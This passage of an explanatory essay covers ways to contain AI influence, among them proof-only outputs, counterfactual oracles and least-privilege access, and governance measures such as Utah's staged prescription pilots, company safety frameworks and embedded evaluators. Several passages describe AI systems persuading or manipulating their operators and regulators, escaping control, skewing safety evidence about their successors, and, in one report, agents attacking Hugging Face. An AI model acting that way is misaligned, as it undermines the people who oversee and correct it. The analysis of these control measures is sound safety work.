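An AI that may output only mathematical proofs has even less opportunity to persuade. In the strictest version, described in *Relevant limited AI*, people choose a precisely stated theorem and the AI submits a proof to a simple checking program. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote.

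If the checker is secure, people can trust a 1 even if they distrust the AI completely. They learn much less from a 0, because the AI might have found a proof and withheld it, as *Safe but useless* points out. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the method to any yes/no problem where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, an AI could show that a timetable with no clashes exists, although people would still have to find it.

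Such an AI may not be useful enough to matter. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would help stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. The English sentence "I am safe to use" would have to be turned into a mathematical statement before anyone could prove it. They argue that anyone who could define safety that precisely for a huge computer program would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI directly.

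But proofs can be useful without settling whether an AI is safe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that people define exact limits on what may happen, and require an AI to prove that each action it recommends stays within them. Software is the most developed example. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write programs and prove them correct in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The program that checks the results needs only about 300 lines of code.

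An AI that hands over a whole program sends far more than one bit of information, and a proof about that program covers only the properties people thought to specify. For example, a hospital could demand proof that its pump software never delivers more than 5 milligrams of a drug per hour, but the proof wouldn't show that this rate is safe for a particular patient.

### The objection that useful advice is a way out

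Yudkowsky and Soares would object that any AI useful enough to invent new technology can still act through someone like Alice, who follows its instructions without fully understanding them. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they call a request to invent a technology "an incredibly rich channel of influence". Inspecting the invention wouldn't protect Alice, because it would be like trying to understand a machine built by aliens with a strong reason to trick her.

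*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* responds to a suggestion from some senior people in the field that a very persuasive AI, acting only by talking, could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The paper argues that such an AI would need a detailed understanding of how people think and react, which it could also use to work out how to escape its operators' control.

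Useful answers must influence people, as the objection says, but that influence is much less dangerous when the AI has nothing to gain from it. Heitzig notes that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to affect what they do. The flood forecast might cause thousands of people to move, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from where they go. Alice can safely carry out an AI's instructions if they are sound and the AI has nothing it wants to achieve through her.

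This reply depends on the AI pursuing the reward its designers chose. An AI that developed another aim during training might sacrifice reward to get free, in which case a scoring rule would not restrain it. Bengio and colleagues try to make such aims unlikely, but their argument still needs testing on a working system.

The reply is also weakest for the inventions Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. An automated scorer can't easily grade a blueprint for an unfamiliar machine, and people may not know which properties to prove. The reply works better for weather forecasts, verified software or drug candidates that will go through clinical trials. People can get much of the benefit of these without trusting the AI's explanation.

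### What protects a regulator who reads the answers

A regulator may never talk to an AI but still rely on its published forecasts or safety analyses. Some of these designs protect such a reader, while others protect mainly the operator:

| Design | Operator | Distant regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Screened and trained operators | Makes them harder to trick | No direct protection |
| Narrow channel | Limits each answer | Limits each answer, but many published answers add up |
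| Counterfactual oracle | Influence earns the AI nothing | Influence earns the AI nothing |
| Boxed myopic AI | The AI still gains by convincing them | Influence earns the AI nothing once it has learned a benign model |
| Disinterested predictor | Training gives no reward for influence | Training gives no reward for influence |
| Proof-only output | Can trust a valid proof | Can trust a valid proof after checking what it proves |

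The boxed myopic AI design protects the regulator's judgement better than the operator's. The AI's reward is final before anyone outside reads its work, so it gains nothing by persuading them. But if it convinces the operator of something false, the operator may publish it in good faith. The company could also remove the protection by waiting to score the AI until the regulator had accepted or rejected its report, because the AI would then gain by persuading the regulator.

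A counterfactual oracle treats every reader alike, provided that erased answers stay hidden from all of them. Proofs have the further advantage that regulators can rerun the checker themselves without trusting the AI or the company. But regulators need enough expertise to notice when a company has proved something true but irrelevant.

None of these designs stops people from using an AI to persuade a regulator for their own ends, even if the AI answers honestly and has nothing to gain. A company could ask a counterfactual oracle 20 questions and publish only the most favourable answer. It could also ask a disinterested predictor how likely the regulator is to accept each of several draft letters, then send the one with the best chance.

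## Safeguards against careless deployment and weakened rules

Even an honest AI with nothing to gain can do harm if a technician connects it to the wrong network, or if a company uses it to talk a regulator out of a rule. Preventing this means restricting what people can do. Engineers can limit how much access any one person can give an AI, and governments can make it harder to relax a safety rule quickly. AI companies have also set rules for themselves, but they can change those rules.

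### Limiting the damage from one mistake

Giving an AI only the access its task requires, known as the principle of least privilege, protects against both carelessness and persuasion. An operator with no authority over a hospital's drug pumps can't connect an AI to them, either by accident or because the AI asked. Access should also end when the task does. If an agent needs a database for two hours a week, switching off its access the rest of the time removes about 99% of the hours in which it could misuse the data.

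After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes new network controls designed to keep an agent that breaks into one service from reaching the internet. In a fault tree, this replaces a single point of failure with an AND gate, because two barriers now have to fail.

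A fail-safe puts a system into a safe condition when something goes wrong. For a drug pump, that might mean returning to the last dose a doctor set, since stopping a drug suddenly can hurt a patient. Air traffic control has no equally simple safe condition, because aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. Its fail-safe would have to include human controllers who could still take over.

A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit. For an AI agent, the trigger might be a burst of unusual network connections. Persuasion doesn't work on a simple automatic switch, but an AI might persuade the person who resets it. Requiring a second person who hasn't been working with the AI to approve the reset would make that harder.

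False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in 100,000 is dangerous. Its circuit breaker catches 90% of the dangerous sessions but also stops one safe session in 1,000. It would stop about ten safe sessions every day and a dangerous one only about every 11 days. With more than 100 false alarms for each real one, staff would be tempted to ignore the alarms or raise the limit.

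OpenAI now makes pausing the default response to its most severe alerts unless staff can quickly rule out a real problem. The company estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A small business running agents on a tight budget may decide not to pay for that.

### Utah's staged approval

Staged approval gives an AI more freedom in steps, as evidence about its safety builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

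The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a bad prescription. Later patients may already have used the wrong treatment by the time anybody notices. The early stages also show how reliable the AI is, but only roughly. The following figures assume one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every fault:

| True share of prescriptions that are faulty | Chance of finding a fault in the first 100 patients | Chance of finding a fault in the first 500 patients |
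|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

This is reasonable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be far too weak for an AI that set doses in intensive care. An AI that made one fatal error per 1,000 patients would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 reviews without an error.

The weekly sample is meant to catch later problems, such as a software update that makes the AI worse. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checked 50 of them, and an update made 2% of all prescriptions faulty. The physician would have a 64% chance of finding a fault each week, and the AI would issue about 30 faulty prescriptions on average before the physician found one. Real physicians may do worse, because someone who has just approved 100 good prescriptions may read the next one less carefully.

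Utah was already running a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Descriptions of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because an AI that reliably renews prescriptions for blood pressure drugs might still make mistakes with antidepressants.

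The Doctronic pilot operates under what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls "regulatory relief". The state relaxed its rules for one company, for one task and on stated conditions. If the results are bad, ending the agreement should be much easier than restoring a law the state repealed for everyone.

### Whether company frameworks cover manipulation

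Utah imposes its conditions on companies, but the developers of the most capable models have also published their own safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The three best-known developers treat manipulation very differently in their frameworks.

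Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google DeepMind (2026) tests its models in randomised experiments that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

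Google DeepMind's framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that people use the AI to manipulate others. Its safeguards against misuse apply to models the company releases, not to internal use by staff. So the manipulation threshold does little to protect an engineer from manipulation by an unreleased model. A separate threshold covers models that might evade oversight and undermine human control, and for those models the company does consider risky internal uses.

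OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other kinds of capability. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but defines levels of danger only for the other three. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts, but is less convincing for a private conversation with an official, which may look like ordinary advice.

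Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion, but its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings comes closest to describing an AI that manipulates its own gatekeepers. The policy warns that AI used throughout an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety, and that similar risks may later arise in governments.

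| Framework | How it treats manipulation | Whose manipulation it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | People misusing an AI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not a tracked category | – |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed as a risk, with no levels of danger | People running influence campaigns |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate threshold, but part of the misalignment risk | The AI itself |

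Anthropic also recommends controls on people. It thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should prevent even their chief executives from getting around the rules on how staff may use that AI. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

In its first safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers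 stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

Anthropic's remaining commitments are conditional. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay as long as necessary to show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's progress could therefore end the delay even if no one has made the model safer. Anthropic also promises to delay if its competitors have strong safety measures it has not matched, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

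*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi says the change abandons a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. The defence is a fair reading of the old text, but it also means the original promise was weaker than it sounded.

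Few people control changes to Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some tightened the rules, such as the April 2026 revisions, which gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. But a May 2025 version narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

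A company can also be more careful than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it had also delayed training. Anthropic paused without a binding pledge, so it is free to end the pause when it chooses.

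The US government has so far relied on similar promises. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

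Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that goes further. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside AI companies. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules on the pace of AI development as a whole. These are only proposals, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

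### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators have already started work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from the research group METR had access similar to employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

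Embedded evaluators mainly guard against careless development. They could also expose an AI that was misleading its developers, because they can look at evidence that neither the company's staff nor its AI chose to show them. They might have asked why OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert, for example. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their power, since bank regulators can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can publish a warning and Anthropic decides how to respond. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions.

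METR's review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what outside scrutiny can add. The report, published in August, concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess in October was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

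If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, even if the company is just as careful as before. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and redacts so much that outsiders couldn't properly judge the conclusions, or when the trust asks for one. The company's August report also contains a review by Claude, its own AI. That may catch errors, but an AI with something to hide would be a poor judge of its own risk. Anthropic recognises the problem, since its policy calls for very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments.

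### Protecting the rules themselves

Embedded evaluators can't help much if a legislature repeals the rule that a company would otherwise have to follow. Governments can protect rules by requiring more people to agree before anyone loosens them, or by making it easier to check where an argument came from. Some of these measures exist, at least in part:

| Measure | What it protects against | Status in December 2026 |
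|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval of major AI deployments | One agency or company giving AI control of a safety-critical system | Proposal |
| Verified identity for public comments | Forged support or opposition | Proposal, though California bans using AI to impersonate commenters |
| Disclosure of AI drafting | Errors or slanted reasoning that nobody has checked | Proposal, though US agencies must give reasons for their rules |
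| Delay before loosening a safety rule | Haste and short-lived persuasion | Exists for most US regulations, through public comment |
| Second approval | One careless or easily persuaded official | Exists in some cases, such as Waymo's expansion in California; a proposal as a general rule |

Requiring legislative approval for major deployments would make it much less dangerous for an AI to persuade one official, because a legislature hears from opponents and votes in public. The rule would need to define "major" clearly, perhaps as any deployment that gives an AI authority over a safety-critical system. Legislators can also be lobbied, and their approval wouldn't prevent accidents such as an engineer plugging in the wrong cable.

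Requiring commenters to verify their identity would make forged comments harder to send, but it might deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as an employee who knows that a company's safety figures are false. An agency could let such people prove their identity to an official without publishing their names. Verification also wouldn't show who paid for a campaign or whether AI wrote the letters. Stricter rules for loosening existing protections would not have changed the result in the South Coast air-quality case, because the board rejected a new protection and kept its existing rules.

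Disclosing that AI drafted a document helps mainly if officials also disclose the instructions they gave it and the sources it used. A label alone may not make readers more sceptical, judging by the experiment in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But if a court or an opponent could see that an official had asked the AI only for reasons to repeal a rule, they would know to look for the arguments against repeal.

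A delay before rules are loosened gives opponents time to reply and the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade. To work, a law meant to slow the loosening of rules would have to cover exemptions and decisions not to enforce a rule, as well as formal changes to the rule's text.

A second approval works best if the second person uses different evidence. Suppose an official wrongly approves 20% of dangerous exemptions. If a second official with the same error rate also had to approve each exemption, and judged independently, only 4% would get through. But if both officials read the same AI summary, and half of each official's mistakes came from misleading summaries that fooled them both, about 11% would get through. Giving the second official a separate analysis, or a human expert to consult, would bring the figure closer to 4%.

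### The risk of locking in mistakes

The main objection to all these measures is that they protect bad rules as well as good ones. The first rules for a new technology are often wrong because nobody has much experience with it yet. For example, Anthropic's policy used to list the specific safeguards it would need at each level of danger, but the company found this "overly rigid" for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that regulators will have to change some rules that prevent useful applications of AI. If an AI could diagnose a disease better than doctors, more patients would die with every month of unnecessary delay.

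Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose an agency considers 100 proposals to loosen safety rules, of which 80 are sensible and 20 are dangerous. A single official approves 90% of the sensible proposals and 20% of the dangerous ones:

| Who must approve | Sensible changes approved | Dangerous changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 72 | 4 |
| Two officials, judging independently | About 65 | About 1 |

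The second approval prevents about three dangerous changes and blocks about seven sensible ones. It is worthwhile only if the harm from the average dangerous change is at least a little over twice the benefit of the average sensible one. A rule on cooling a nuclear reactor would easily pass that test, but a rule on the format of safety paperwork probably wouldn't. Requiring a second approval for every change would do more harm than requiring it only for safety-critical systems.

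Officials may also be reluctant to impose rules that are hard to loosen. If lifting the June restriction on Anthropic's models had required a year of consultation, officials might have hesitated to impose it, and Anthropic would have had much more reason to fight them. Emergency restrictions therefore need to be quicker to lift than permanent rules, preferably through a process that makes officials publish their reasons.

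Pilots like Utah's let a regulator correct a rule without abandoning it, because a mistake affects a limited number of people and the state can withdraw its permission. Expiry dates also keep mistakes from becoming permanent, but a good rule could lapse because a divided legislature failed to renew it. For safety-critical systems, it would be safer to set a review date and keep the rule in force until somebody changes it.
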